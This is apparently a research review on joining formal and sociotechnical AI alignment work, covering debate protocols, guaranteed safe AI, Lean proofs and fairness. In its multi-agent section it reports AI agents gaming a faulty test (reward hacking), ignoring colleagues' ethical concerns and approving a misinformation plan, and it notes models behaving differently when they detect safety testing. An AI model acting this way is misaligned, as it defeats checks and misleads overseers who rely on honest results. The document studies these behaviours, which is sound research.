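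Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, had people debate physics problems before human judges and found that the assumption mattered a great deal. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a quick test shows is not prime. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but an honest opponent who could reliably say which one would be able to factor the number, which nobody has done.

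The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because honest ones are often long too. Two of the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure about a single step to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that it is wrong only if it has many flaws. Irving and others had raised the possibility of this kind of problem years before, but debates between people about icebergs showed how easily it arises.

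### Betting on where the flaw is

Theorists then had a precise problem to solve. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gave rules under which an honest debater with limited computing power can win, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument. For a large piece of software, that would mean documenting every line in enough detail to answer any criticism in advance.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short debates but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim where she thinks his probability is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. After a fixed number of rounds, human judgment settles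 the last subclaim.

Suppose Alice has hidden one false subclaim among ten and doesn't know which it is. Bob can say that exactly one is false, so the main claim fails, and that each has a 90 per cent chance of being true. If Alice bets that his probability for one subclaim is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 otherwise, for an average gain of zero. Betting that it is too high also gains her nothing on average. She can profit only if she knows something about the subclaims that Bob's probabilities leave out, and obfuscation works because she has no such knowledge.

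Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under these rules, Bob has a strategy that keeps a dishonest Alice's winnings low on average and needs computing effort comparable to hers. They also prove that an honest Alice can win against any Bob, but only if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable.

Stability has an exact meaning. If each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ times ε of changing, where ρ is a fixed number. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim that a majority do, so ρ is 4. For a 100-step proof, ρ is 100, because an error in any one step is enough to invalidate it.

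The protocol therefore suits claims that rest on plenty of separate evidence, and it will reject some true claims that rest on a delicate chain of reasoning. It is sensible to err this way when people judge the individual steps imprecisely. Nobody yet knows how many important questions have stable arguments. The effort is also only loosely "comparable" in practice, because the bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims, and this factor is about a billion for ten subclaims.

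The first version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to others, and the proof failed. Three of the paper's authors found the error and fixed it by using each subclaim's overall probability instead. A mistake this large in an informal proposal for overseeing AI could go unnoticed for years, because readers would have no specific line to identify as wrong.

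The repaired definition also led to a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) notes that the definition matches a quantity already known in complexity theory, and uses this to design the protocol. Bob either chooses a subclaim to pursue or shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses.

If Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support a claim when the majority do not, she must have misreported at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has about a one in four chance of finding a misreported paper by picking one at random. If she says that only 50 of the 99 support it, she may have misreported just one, and Bob should object to the argument instead of picking a paper. If every claim rests on 99 others, 66 of which Alice says hold, and this continues through five levels, a single debate has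 about a one in a thousand chance of catching her lie, and about 3,000 debates will almost certainly catch it. Checking everything would mean judging more than nine billion claims.

This protocol works for each individual question, whereas the earlier guarantee held only on average over many questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy regardless of what the other does, which should make training more stable.

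Li and colleagues then proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that answers questions in some unknown way. This result is unusual and rather valuable because it shows mathematically that theorists need to know more about people. To handle more problems, they will have to assume something about how people judge.

Even the black box assumes a lot, because it gives a correct answer whenever a debater reaches it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that work on debate generally assumes some function encodes our true preferences, and that this function is hard for us to compute but easy for an AI system. The paper argues that research should focus on how systems learn, which a theorem about perfect play leaves out.

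Experiments with real models give debate some support. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used weaker models to judge stronger ones' answers to programming and logic problems. In three of five pairings, adding a critic improved the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 percentage points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, it made no difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them, though five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

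Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single criticism accounted for nearly all of debate's effect, though in the theory debate gets its power from many rounds. The most likely explanation is that these answers were short enough for a judge to check once someone had pointed out the mistake. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about arguments too long for the judge to read, which debate was invented to handle.

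### A guarantee and its three parts

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems in critical uses need a quantitative guarantee as well as tests. It draws a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. The proposed guarantee relies on three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can check.

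For example, suppose an AI system operates the drain of a water tank 10 metres deep. The specification is that the water must never rise above 10 metres. According to the world model, the inflow raises the level by at most 2 metres an hour, an open drain lowers it by 3, and a sensor reads the level correctly once an hour. The AI controls the drain freely while the reading is below 7 metres. At 7 or above, a simple override opens the drain until the next reading.

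If the water starts below 9 metres, it will stay below 9. From a reading under 7, it can rise by at most 2 before the next reading, and from a reading between 7 and 9, it falls by at least 1. This holds for every sequence of inflows in the model, for as long as the tank runs, however strangely the AI behaves.

The hard part is thinking of the 9-metre line, after which the checking is easy. More complicated systems need more complicated lines. Nora Ammann, who directs a British programme based on this approach, hopes that AI will search for them while a small, trusted program does the checking (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*).

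If a storm raises the water level by 5 metres an hour, a reading just under 7 metres will be almost 12 metres an hour later. The street floods, even though the proof is still correct.

Critics of guaranteed safe AI object that nobody can supply a faithful model of the physical world, where sensors stick, drains block, and people prop valves open. For a system that writes emails or gives medical advice, the model would also have to predict what readers do next, and no science can do that with close to the necessary precision.

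Defenders reply that the model doesn't have to be complete. Dalrymple and colleagues require it to include only the effects relevant to the specification, and they allow it to exaggerate the dangers. If the worst storm on record raised the tank's level by 1 metre an hour, an engineer can assume 2. They also allow several models at once when experts disagree. Ammann's programme adds monitoring during use, so an alarm would sound if the level rose faster than the model permits.

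This is a good answer for tanks, railways and electricity grids, since engineers already rely on such models. But if an AI system could talk the night operator into disconnecting the override, that effect would certainly be relevant to the specification, so a model of the tank would have to include the operator. Guarantees in narrow domains can make particular systems safe, but they can't show that a general-purpose assistant is safe unless people agree to let powerful AI act only through narrow, verified channels.

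### Safeguarded AI changes course

The British research agency ARIA set out to build that agreement. Its £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA originally planned to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in critical domains under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade people that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers".

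The plan has since changed substantially. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency cancelled a strand of machine learning research just before applications closed, because ordinary frontier models were about to gain the abilities the research was meant to develop. The £18 million set aside for it went into tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. The first-round projects continued, including one on medicine supply chains whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry.

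ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, states that rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann adds in the revised plan of May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Neither source gives the difficulty of modelling the physical world as a reason for the programme's move to software, though that difficulty is smallest there. Software runs according to the rules of its language and processor, which people wrote down, so building the world model is mostly a matter of looking them up, whereas nobody has written a comparable manual for physical systems such as storms.

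Eight projects now share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. Their targets include software that confines AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices.

There was already good evidence that verified software resists attack. In a programme run by the American defence agency DARPA from 2012 to 2017, expert attackers failed to break verified flight-control software, including some for a manned helicopter. But verification was laborious. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) reports that verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, or roughly a line and a half per person per working day.

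### Cheap proofs

AI has changed how much work formalization takes. Lean is a language for writing mathematics and programs so that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. Lean's timeline lists as news for January 2026 that an AI system had solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam competition for undergraduates. By November 2026, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

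Somebody needs to read the statement that those lines prove, even though nobody needs to read the lines themselves. People had written a formal statement of the hypothesis before the proof existed. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they added it to Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, along with the theory of the functions it refers to. If one of those definitions had been wrong, the kernel could have certified a proof of something else. The risk was small here because mathematicians had agreed for well over a century on what the hypothesis means.

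In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that the company formulated its results fully in Lean. A theorem about those equations is true whether or not they describe the water in a particular tank, so making proofs easier to produce does not help with a stuck sensor in that tank.

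Formalization has already brought considerable gains in software. In a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications that Ammann cites, general-purpose models produced verified code for 82 per cent of the tasks in one proof language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third. Early in 2026, the organisation that develops Lean used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, and to prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

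It is useful to have a proof that a compression library can always recover the original file. But a program that left every file unchanged would pass the same test, and the proof would not show that a requirement is missing. To rule that program out, somebody has to add that typical files should get smaller, and then decide which files are typical and how much smaller is enough.

Dalrymple told ARIA that the kernel's feedback is much harder to hack than ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover every case, not just the tested ones. That is true of the program, but the specification can still be exploited. It is a proxy for what people want, and an AI system rewarded for proofs might learn to satisfy its wording without doing what people want, just as the boat learned to collect power-ups. As proofs get easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications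 and the assumptions around them, and part of the programme is developing ways for people to write and audit these. People also disagree about whose preferences the specifications should contain.

Some projects already divide the work this way. In Tau Ceti, a project described on Lean's website, people choose which mathematics to formalize next, AI systems write and review the proofs, and Lean's kernel checks them.

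Developers of AI agents could soon use proofs that are easy to produce. A company might demand a proof that an agent can't write to any file outside its own folder. That is a claim about ordinary software, so proving it doesn't require understanding the agent's motives. The company couldn't yet ask for a proof that the agent never deceives its user, even if finding proofs becomes much easier, because there is no accepted formal statement of deception to start from.

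### What the successes share

The formal work that has succeeded began with a concept whose meaning stayed stable while people reasoned about it. "Prime number" is the extreme case, and "writes outside its folder" is nearly as stable. "Reward hacking" was stable enough for two groups to define it differently and see exactly where their definitions differed.

It also made claims that others could check and find flawed, as three researchers did with the first version of stability. And it could be connected back to real systems. Amazon's cloud business, for example, uses a language called Cedar to state who may access what. Its engineers prove security properties of a model of Cedar written in Lean. Because the proofs cover only the model, the engineers also give the model and the production code the same inputs and compare the results, to test whether the model still resembles the code that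 customers use.

Of the three cases, debate has the least complete route from theory to practice. Human experiments revealed the flaw in the original theory, but nobody has yet shown that the newer protocols work on questions too hard for the judge. MIRI's work on ideal agents had exact concepts and checkable theorems, but its leaders stopped expecting it to reach real systems in time.

An easy way to test whether a concept is ready to be formalized would be to ask two people who disagree about AI policy to formalize it separately. They would probably produce much the same definition of "the agent writes outside its folder", but in defining "the agent treats its users fairly" they might not even agree on who counts as a user.

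## Which parts of alignment work lose when they are formalized?

Formalization does harm when writing a definition requires settling a dispute about values. An exact model needs a boundary and a measure of success. If the people affected still disagree about these, the modeller settles the argument for them, often without noticing, and later readers see only a neutral-looking number. Formalization can do the most harm to decisions about whose values count. It has also harmed research on how AI systems behave in groups and on how to measure safety, but better formal work could repair much of that damage.

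### Five traps

Researchers on fairness in machine learning encountered this problem early. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that fairness is a property of whole institutions, such as courts and employers, not just of the software they use. Its main example is the risk score that American judges see when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The paper describes five mistakes, which it calls traps, and developers of current AI systems can make all of them.

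The framing trap is the mistake of leaving out part of the system that is supposed to be fair. Suppose a clinic's AI recommends urgent appointments for 20 per cent of patients in each of two districts, and its maker guarantees equal treatment. If the receptionists act on 90 per cent of the recommendations for the first district and 60 per cent for the second, 18 per cent of patients get urgent appointments in the first and 12 per cent in the second. The clinic then treats the districts unequally, even though the software meets the guarantee.

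Programmers learn to admire code that works anywhere, which leads them into the portability trap of reusing a system where it doesn't fit. A company might reuse its homework helper's safety filter in a chatbot for a poison-control centre. The filter would block questions about lethal doses, which the nurses there need to ask.

The formalism trap is treating a mathematical definition as the whole meaning of a contested idea. Suppose an AI system checks 100 benefit claims in each of two towns, and 50 of the claims are fraudulent in the first town and 20 in the second. In both towns the system catches 80 per cent of the fraudulent claims, and 80 per cent of the claims it flags are fraudulent. The system treats the towns equally by these two measures, but it flags 10 of the 50 honest claimants in the first town and 4 of the 80 in the second, so an honest claimant is four times as likely to be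 investigated in the first.

No adjustment can make all three rates equal across the towns if the towns differ in their rate of fraud and the system catches some fraud but also accuses some honest people. Selbst and colleagues point out that we can't use mathematics to decide which rate matters most. If a hiring system wrongly scores an applicant as promising, the employer holds an extra interview, whereas if a court's system wrongly scores a defendant as high-risk, that person stays in jail.

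People also change their behaviour when a new technology arrives, and designers who forget this fall into the ripple effect trap. Großmann notes that many institutions rely on the effort it takes to send them anything. When AI can write hundreds of objections to a planning application with almost no effort, the objections can overwhelm the planning office even if every letter is accurate and polite.

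Finally, the solutionism trap is assuming that the best solution involves technology. If claimants can't understand a benefits office's form, the office could spend a year testing a chatbot to explain it, when shortening the form might be enough. Ackoff's example of the handyman with the screwdriver illustrates the same mistake.

Selbst and colleagues explain why such mistakes last with a term from the sociology of technology, "rhetorical closure", which means that people describe a problem as solved and move on. A city that buys software with a built-in fairness measure may stop asking whether its decisions are fair. The public can change its mind about fairness through elections and court cases, but somebody then has to remember to update the software. Selbst and colleagues object to letting researchers choose between mathematical definitions of fairness by default, but they don't reject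 the definitions themselves, since different ones can serve different groups.

### A vote with no winner

Suppose a company asks three people how its chatbot should handle a question about abortion. The chatbot could give an opinion, set out both sides, or decline to answer.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Give an opinion | Set out both sides | Decline |
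| Ben | Set out both sides | Decline | Give an opinion |
| Cara | Decline | Give an opinion | Set out both sides |

All three rankings make sense. Cara, for example, wants chatbots to stay out of politics, but would rather have a frank chatbot than one that pretends to be neutral.

Ann and Cara prefer giving an opinion to presenting both sides. Ann and Ben prefer presenting both sides to declining. Ben and Cara prefer declining to giving an opinion. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so majority voting gives no consistent ranking. If the company holds two votes in a row, it can get any result by choosing which pair to put first. For instance, if the first vote is between giving an opinion and presenting both sides, giving an opinion wins, then loses to declining in the second vote.

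The usual method of training on human comparisons would hide all this, because it gives each answer a single score. No set of scores can place giving an opinion above presenting both sides, presenting both sides above declining, and declining above giving an opinion. The best fit gives all three the same score. The company would conclude that people are evenly split on every pair, when in fact each pair has a two-thirds majority and nobody is indifferent.

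The company could instead ask for marks out of ten and add them up, which always produces a ranking, possibly with ties. But Ann could get her way by exaggerating, and nobody can check whether her ten means as much as Ben's. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, every rule for combining people's rankings has at least one of four faults. It sometimes fails to give a consistent ranking, sometimes overrules a unanimous preference, sometimes lets a third option affect the order of two others, or always follows one person. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) cites a similar result for AI systems that have to learn people's preferences under realistic constraints.

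Despite these results, some groups do have a clear winner. If Cara swapped her second and third choices, setting out both sides would beat each of the other options. But a company that builds a rule for combining everybody's preferences has to decide in advance which fault to accept, and that decision will favour some people over others.

Some philosophers therefore suggest agreeing on a fair procedure instead of on values. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, replies that such a procedure can't remove every source of misalignment. LaCroix borrows a framework from economics in which one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent. Misalignment can arise because the agent has the wrong objective, because the principal can't see what the agent is doing, or because several principals want different things.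 A fair procedure mainly helps with conflicts among principals.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara draw lots and agree to accept the result, which is that the chatbot should set out both sides. The company's raters may still mistake long answers for balanced ones, and so train the chatbot to write long answers. None of the three can inspect the training data or see what the chatbot tells other people. LaCroix also doubts that any real procedure can be completely fair, because some participants will know more than others and have more influence. These are good reasons not to rely on fair procedures alone, but they aren't reasons to give them up, just as we don't give up fair elections because an election can't repair the roads.

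### Good agents in bad teams

Developers usually test one model at a time, but companies increasingly use AI agents in teams. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compares single agents with teams built from the same model on twelve jobs. Ten were consultancy requests based on cases in which American regulators had acted against a company. One request, for example, was to raise a regional bank's profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory lending. The other two were programming jobs, one to recommend news articles and one to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis when treating someone cost eight times as much as sending them home.

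With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, teams of agents did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. For the consultancy jobs, Shen and colleagues judged ethics by the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. People who rated a sample of the consultancy proposals without knowing their origin gave the single agents' proposals an average of 0.72 and the teams' 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1. Single agents refused more of the jobs, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap in the automated ratings.

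The transcripts suggest how it happened. A manager agent divided the work, and an agent assigned only financial projections did not consider whom the plan might hurt. When agents emailed concerns to the others, the others ignored the emails and then stopped writing to the agents who had sent them. In one programming run, an agent whose own design was more balanced approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation.

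With Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, the teams' ethics penalty fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy jobs and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis job, but stayed at 0.14 in the news job. The GPT models that Shen and colleagues tried showed no overall gap. A group of well-behaved agents can therefore behave badly, but training the individual agents better sometimes prevents this.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied one kind of misbehaviour in much more detail, with 17 experiments and 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with several tests, one of which required a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the faulty test. The table shows what agents based on one OpenAI model did in several of the experiments.

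| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Alone, but told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Shown a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" | 94% |
| Shown an accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| Shown a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Vaid interprets the results as social influence: agents learn from the record what their group tolerates. But the agents in the second row had no teammates to imitate. In another experiment, agents copied a cheat 84 out of 84 times when it was presented as a teammate's work, and 72 out of 84 times when it was presented as their own earlier attempt. Much of the effect seems to come from what an agent has just read, whoever wrote it. The solitary test gave a low figure partly because it left out a sentence about acceptance that many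 real workplaces would include.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three rounds.

The planted cheater can't explain how the cheating began, because it had only six neighbours among 191 live agents (about 3 per cent), and most of the agents that cheated in the first of those rounds had not seen its code. In a follow-up experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after watching six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none did with an empty record, which suggests that seeing those failures led agents to cheat. The spread also depended heavily on the task. On the networks' second problem, none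 of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Most of the experiments used the same model, all of them used programming problems, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. The behaviour is also not universal, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Still, a company that tested the OpenAI model on its own and then put it in a team would have been badly misled. This is the framing trap, because the company would have limited its test to a single agent with no earlier work in front of it. Vaid exposed the trap with an exact definition of cheating and controlled experiments.

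### When the measure replaces the aim

Under a guideline from American employment regulators, a hiring test deserves scrutiny if one group passes at less than 80 per cent of another group's rate. As Selbst and colleagues explain, the next legal questions are whether the test is relevant to the job and whether the employer refused to use an equally effective test that discriminates less. Some researchers turned the 80 per cent figure alone into a mathematical measure of bias.

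Suppose an AI system that sorts job applications passes 50 per cent of men. Its developer can adjust it to pass 40 per cent of women and stop there, even if dropping one irrelevant question would bring both groups to 50 per cent. The developer would then be treating the regulators' threshold for asking questions as the point where it can stop adjusting the system.

Measuring one aim can also lead people to neglect aims that have no number. Selbst and colleagues list seven reasons for punishing a criminal, including deterrence, rehabilitation and retribution. A risk score covers only one of them, keeping the person from committing more crimes by locking them up. A judge who sees a precise figure for that and nothing comparable for rehabilitation may give rehabilitation less weight, even though nobody decided it should matter less.

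The same can happen with safety tests. Navaie argues that a benchmark score of 99.9 per cent is less informative than the 0.1 per cent of cases that failed. Imagine two chatbots that each give acceptable answers to 9,990 of 10,000 test questions. One makes rude jokes in its other ten answers, while the other responds to ten questions in Welsh with working instructions for a nerve agent. A company that releases any model scoring at least 99.9 per cent would release both.

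A model's safety score can rise without the model becoming safer. Großmann cites an experiment in which researchers trained models on texts about how safety evaluations work. The models then refused more of the harmful requests in safety benchmarks, which suggests that they were responding partly to signs that they were being tested.

LaCroix adds that benchmarks influence what researchers count as progress. Once one kind of model does well on a popular benchmark, people improve that kind further, and the alternatives look worse than they are. LaCroix also claims that, for sufficiently complex aims, measuring misalignment is impossible in principle, because anyone who could reliably measure the gap between a system's objective and the true aim could use that measure to design a better objective.

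A measure can be reliable and still too expensive to train on. A hospital could pay three doctors to spend an hour on each of 200 chatbot answers and get a good estimate of how often the chatbot misleads patients. It couldn't do this for the millions of answers that training might need. The theorem on reward hacking concerns scores that a system optimises, and the doctors' judgments stay useful partly because the chatbot isn't trained on them.

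### Is alignment impossible?

Großmann's paper of November 2026 makes the much broader claim that alignment is not well defined, could not be solved even if it were well defined, and would not be enough even if it were solved. The paper contains no theorem of its own, and it relies on other researchers' results for its claim that alignment is unsolvable.

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) considers procedures that examine an AI system and declare it aligned or misaligned. Ideally, such a procedure would be sound (it never approves a misaligned system), complete (it never rejects an aligned one), and tractable (it runs in polynomial time). Agarwal argues that a procedure can have any two of these properties but not all three.

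Part of the argument uses established results about computation. Checking even simple properties of ordinary neural networks is NP-hard, so no fast procedure can handle every network unless P equals NP, which most experts doubt. For systems that can carry out any computation, Rice's theorem of 1953 rules out a general procedure for checking their behavior, however long it runs. Agarwal acknowledges that this stronger result doesn't strictly apply to today's language models, which can take in only a limited amount of text.

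Agarwal's other argument, about testing, has a gap. Suppose a system receives a number between 0 and 1, answers "yes" if the number is above some cut-off, and counts as aligned if the cut-off is 0.05 or less. A system with a cut-off of 0.04 and one with a cut-off of 0.06 behave identically except between those two numbers. However many numbers a tester tries, an aligned system and a misaligned one could still differ only on numbers that weren't tried.

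The argument about testing applies only to testers who can't look inside the system. Agarwal's definition lets the procedure inspect the system itself, which in this example is just a cut-off of 0.04. The procedure could compare that number with 0.05 and approve the system, and it would be sound, complete and very fast. Looking inside also helped in Agarwal's own experiment, where a standard method used a small network's weights to certify its behaviour on 49 per cent of a region containing infinitely many inputs. The three-way conflict still holds for neural networks in general, because the results about computation establish it without the testing argument.

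The results about computation also allow for easy cases. Sudoku is NP-complete if the grid can be any size, yet people regularly solve the puzzles printed in newspapers. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) ignores this difference when it describes five lines of proof as "an airtight case" that alignment is impossible. Großmann describes its result more carefully, as a worst-case result for certain settings and strict safety requirements.

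Developers can also give up completeness and accept a checker that rejects some safe systems, because approving a dangerous system is much worse. If the checker approves only systems it can analyze, developers can try to build systems of that kind.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) prove that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. They point out that engineers could instead build a system from parts and operations that they have already proved safe.

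Melo and colleagues add that a system that always finishes its calculation and takes inputs of fixed length has only finitely many inputs to check. Its alignment is therefore decidable, but checking every input is hardly practical, since about 40 characters of text allow more possible inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) draws the same distinction between questions that no procedure can answer and questions that would take far too long to answer.

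Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to have a second program judge each output and replace any bad one with an acceptable default. The guarantee is only as reliable as the judge, and they say defining the judge is the main difficulty. Choosing the default can also be difficult, because "I can't help with that" is a safe reply to most dangerous requests but not to somebody describing the symptoms of a heart attack.

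Großmann accepts that developers can solve narrow, well-specified problems under restricted conditions, so "not solvable" means only that nobody can give a general guarantee for complex systems in open-ended use. That is probably true, but it is also true of ordinary software, and engineers have still proved important properties of particular programs. Guaranteed safe AI aims for similar conditional guarantees.

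The claim that alignment would not be enough is easier to accept. Großmann describes a small group of hackers who would otherwise give up on an unfamiliar target. An AI system explains the target's architecture, interprets logs and adapts code for them. Each answer might be acceptable on its own, but together they make the attack possible. Nobody could prevent all such harm by training one model well.

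But this doesn't show that the whole endeavour is "misguided", as Großmann's abstract calls it, and the paper ends by saying that alignment research has value. Its main practical advice is to start making institutions more resilient now instead of waiting for a solution. That would be sensible even if alignment were solvable but took another twenty years.

### The formal side's answer

Critics of formalization often depend on it. The voting cycle, for example, is a small theorem. It shows Ann, Ben and Cara that their preferences conflict even though each of them is consistent, and that they need some other way to decide. Without it, they could argue for hours, each convinced that the other two were being unreasonable.

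Formal researchers can also show exactly how parts that are safe separately become unsafe together. *CAGE* (2026) proves that two separate safety checks can both pass when the combination is dangerous. Suppose an AI agent may approve payments of up to 100. The amount it reads may be 10 too low, and it may have mistaken the type of account, in which case the true limit is 85. For a payment that reads as 80, either error alone is harmless, because 90 is below 100 and 80 is below 85. If both errors happen, the agent pays 90 against a limit of 85. The proof shows that, with errors of these sizes, both checks pass but the combination is unsafe for payments that read as more than 75 and up to 85, so an engineer knows where to add a joint check.

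Other researchers work out when parts do combine safely. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) gives a theorem that turns guarantees for separate steps into a limit on the error of the whole chain. It also reports how often a condition needed for one of its guarantees holds, a figure that few informal arguments provide for their assumptions. The condition held for only 20 to 30 per cent of short adversarial queries, but for at least 98 per cent of long paragraphs.

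Großmann makes another point that favours formal work. If nobody writes down what a system is supposed to do before it runs, people can call almost any harm "unintended" afterwards and blame misalignment, so the claim that the system is aligned can never be properly tested. A specification prevents this by fixing the target in advance.

Sociotechnical claims can be hard to test for the same reason. LaCroix proposes that alignment becomes harder as systems become more general, more widely used and relevant to more kinds of people. This is plausible, and LaCroix offers it as a structural claim, not a theorem. But testing it would require measuring how aligned different systems are, which LaCroix says is impossible for complex aims.

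The five traps raise a similar difficulty. Every model leaves something out, so after any failure a critic can find an omission and call it a framing trap. Selbst and colleagues advise designers to include at least one social element alongside the technical ones, and admit that including everything would destroy the benefits of abstraction. They can't say in general which element to include, so a designer may model the receptionists when the problem was the bus timetable.

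Findings about one place may not hold in another either, so people who carry them over risk a portability trap of their own. Selbst and colleagues cite a study of two hospitals where new CT scanners became part of a power struggle between radiologists and technicians. Managers at a third hospital who read the study would know to expect a conflict, but they wouldn't know who would win or what to do about it.

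The difficulty is greatest for systems that don't exist yet. Sociologists can watch how judges use a risk score, but not how a government would use a superintelligent adviser. Theorists can at least reason about such a system, though their conclusions will be wrong if it doesn't fit their assumptions. Sociotechnical researchers can study how people have handled powerful advisers and institutions in the past, which is useful if the new system resembles them.

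### What resists formalization, and what has only been done badly

We can sort these cases by asking whether people would still disagree if they knew all the facts. Everyone could know all three error rates for the benefit claims and still disagree about which should be equal. Ann, Ben and Cara could read every study of political chatbots and keep their rankings. These disagreements resist formalization in principle. Mathematicians can describe the options and show which demands conflict, but people still have to choose. Rittel and Webber's wicked problems also belong in this group.

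In other cases the formal work was poor, and more facts or a better definition would help. A company that averages its raters' judgements could keep a record of each rater's choices. A developer who tests each agent alone can add a shared record and some teammates. An employer can follow the 80 per cent check with the next questions in the legal test.

Some attempts at formalization come too early. The factory's analyst charged 10 per unit for fumes that nobody had measured. Measurements could show how many people the fumes make ill, which would base that part of the charge on evidence, but people would still disagree about how much the owner should pay for each illness.

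LaCroix gives AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as a case where alignment is comparatively easy because the aim is narrow and easy to state exactly. A general-purpose chatbot is much harder to align because only some of the questions its developers face can be answered by measurement. They can define what it means to invent a court case and count how often the chatbot does it, but they can't determine by counting whether it should tell a teenager that her parents are wrong.

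## How can formal and sociotechnical work be joined in practice?

The most promising approach is for people to decide what an AI system is for and who is responsible for it, turn as much of that as possible into exact requirements, and then check, once the system is in use, whether those were the right requirements. Several existing methods do part of this. Researchers have shown that these methods uncover problems and produce usable documents, but have hardly tested whether they make AI systems safer.

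### An illustration: two purposes for one assistant

Suppose a benefits office wants an AI assistant to answer claimants' questions and help with their forms. This example, whose figures are also invented, shows how to turn a root definition (SSM's short statement of a purpose) into something a programmer can test.

The agency might define the assistant as "a system to handle claims by answering questions and checking forms, in order to pay the right people at a reasonable cost". A claimant might prefer "a system to get people the money they are owed by telling them what to apply for, in order to keep them housed and fed".

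Both sides want the assistant to give good advice about an extra housing payment. Staff have to assess every application, so the agency requires at least 80 per cent of the applications the assistant recommends to succeed. Claimants are more afraid of missing out, so they require the assistant to recommend an application to at least 90 per cent of the people who qualify. A programmer can test the assistant against both requirements on 1,000 past cases that experts have checked by hand.

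| Assistant's assessment | People | People who qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to qualify | 100 | 90 |
| Might qualify | 100 | 40 |
| Unlikely to qualify | 800 | 10 |

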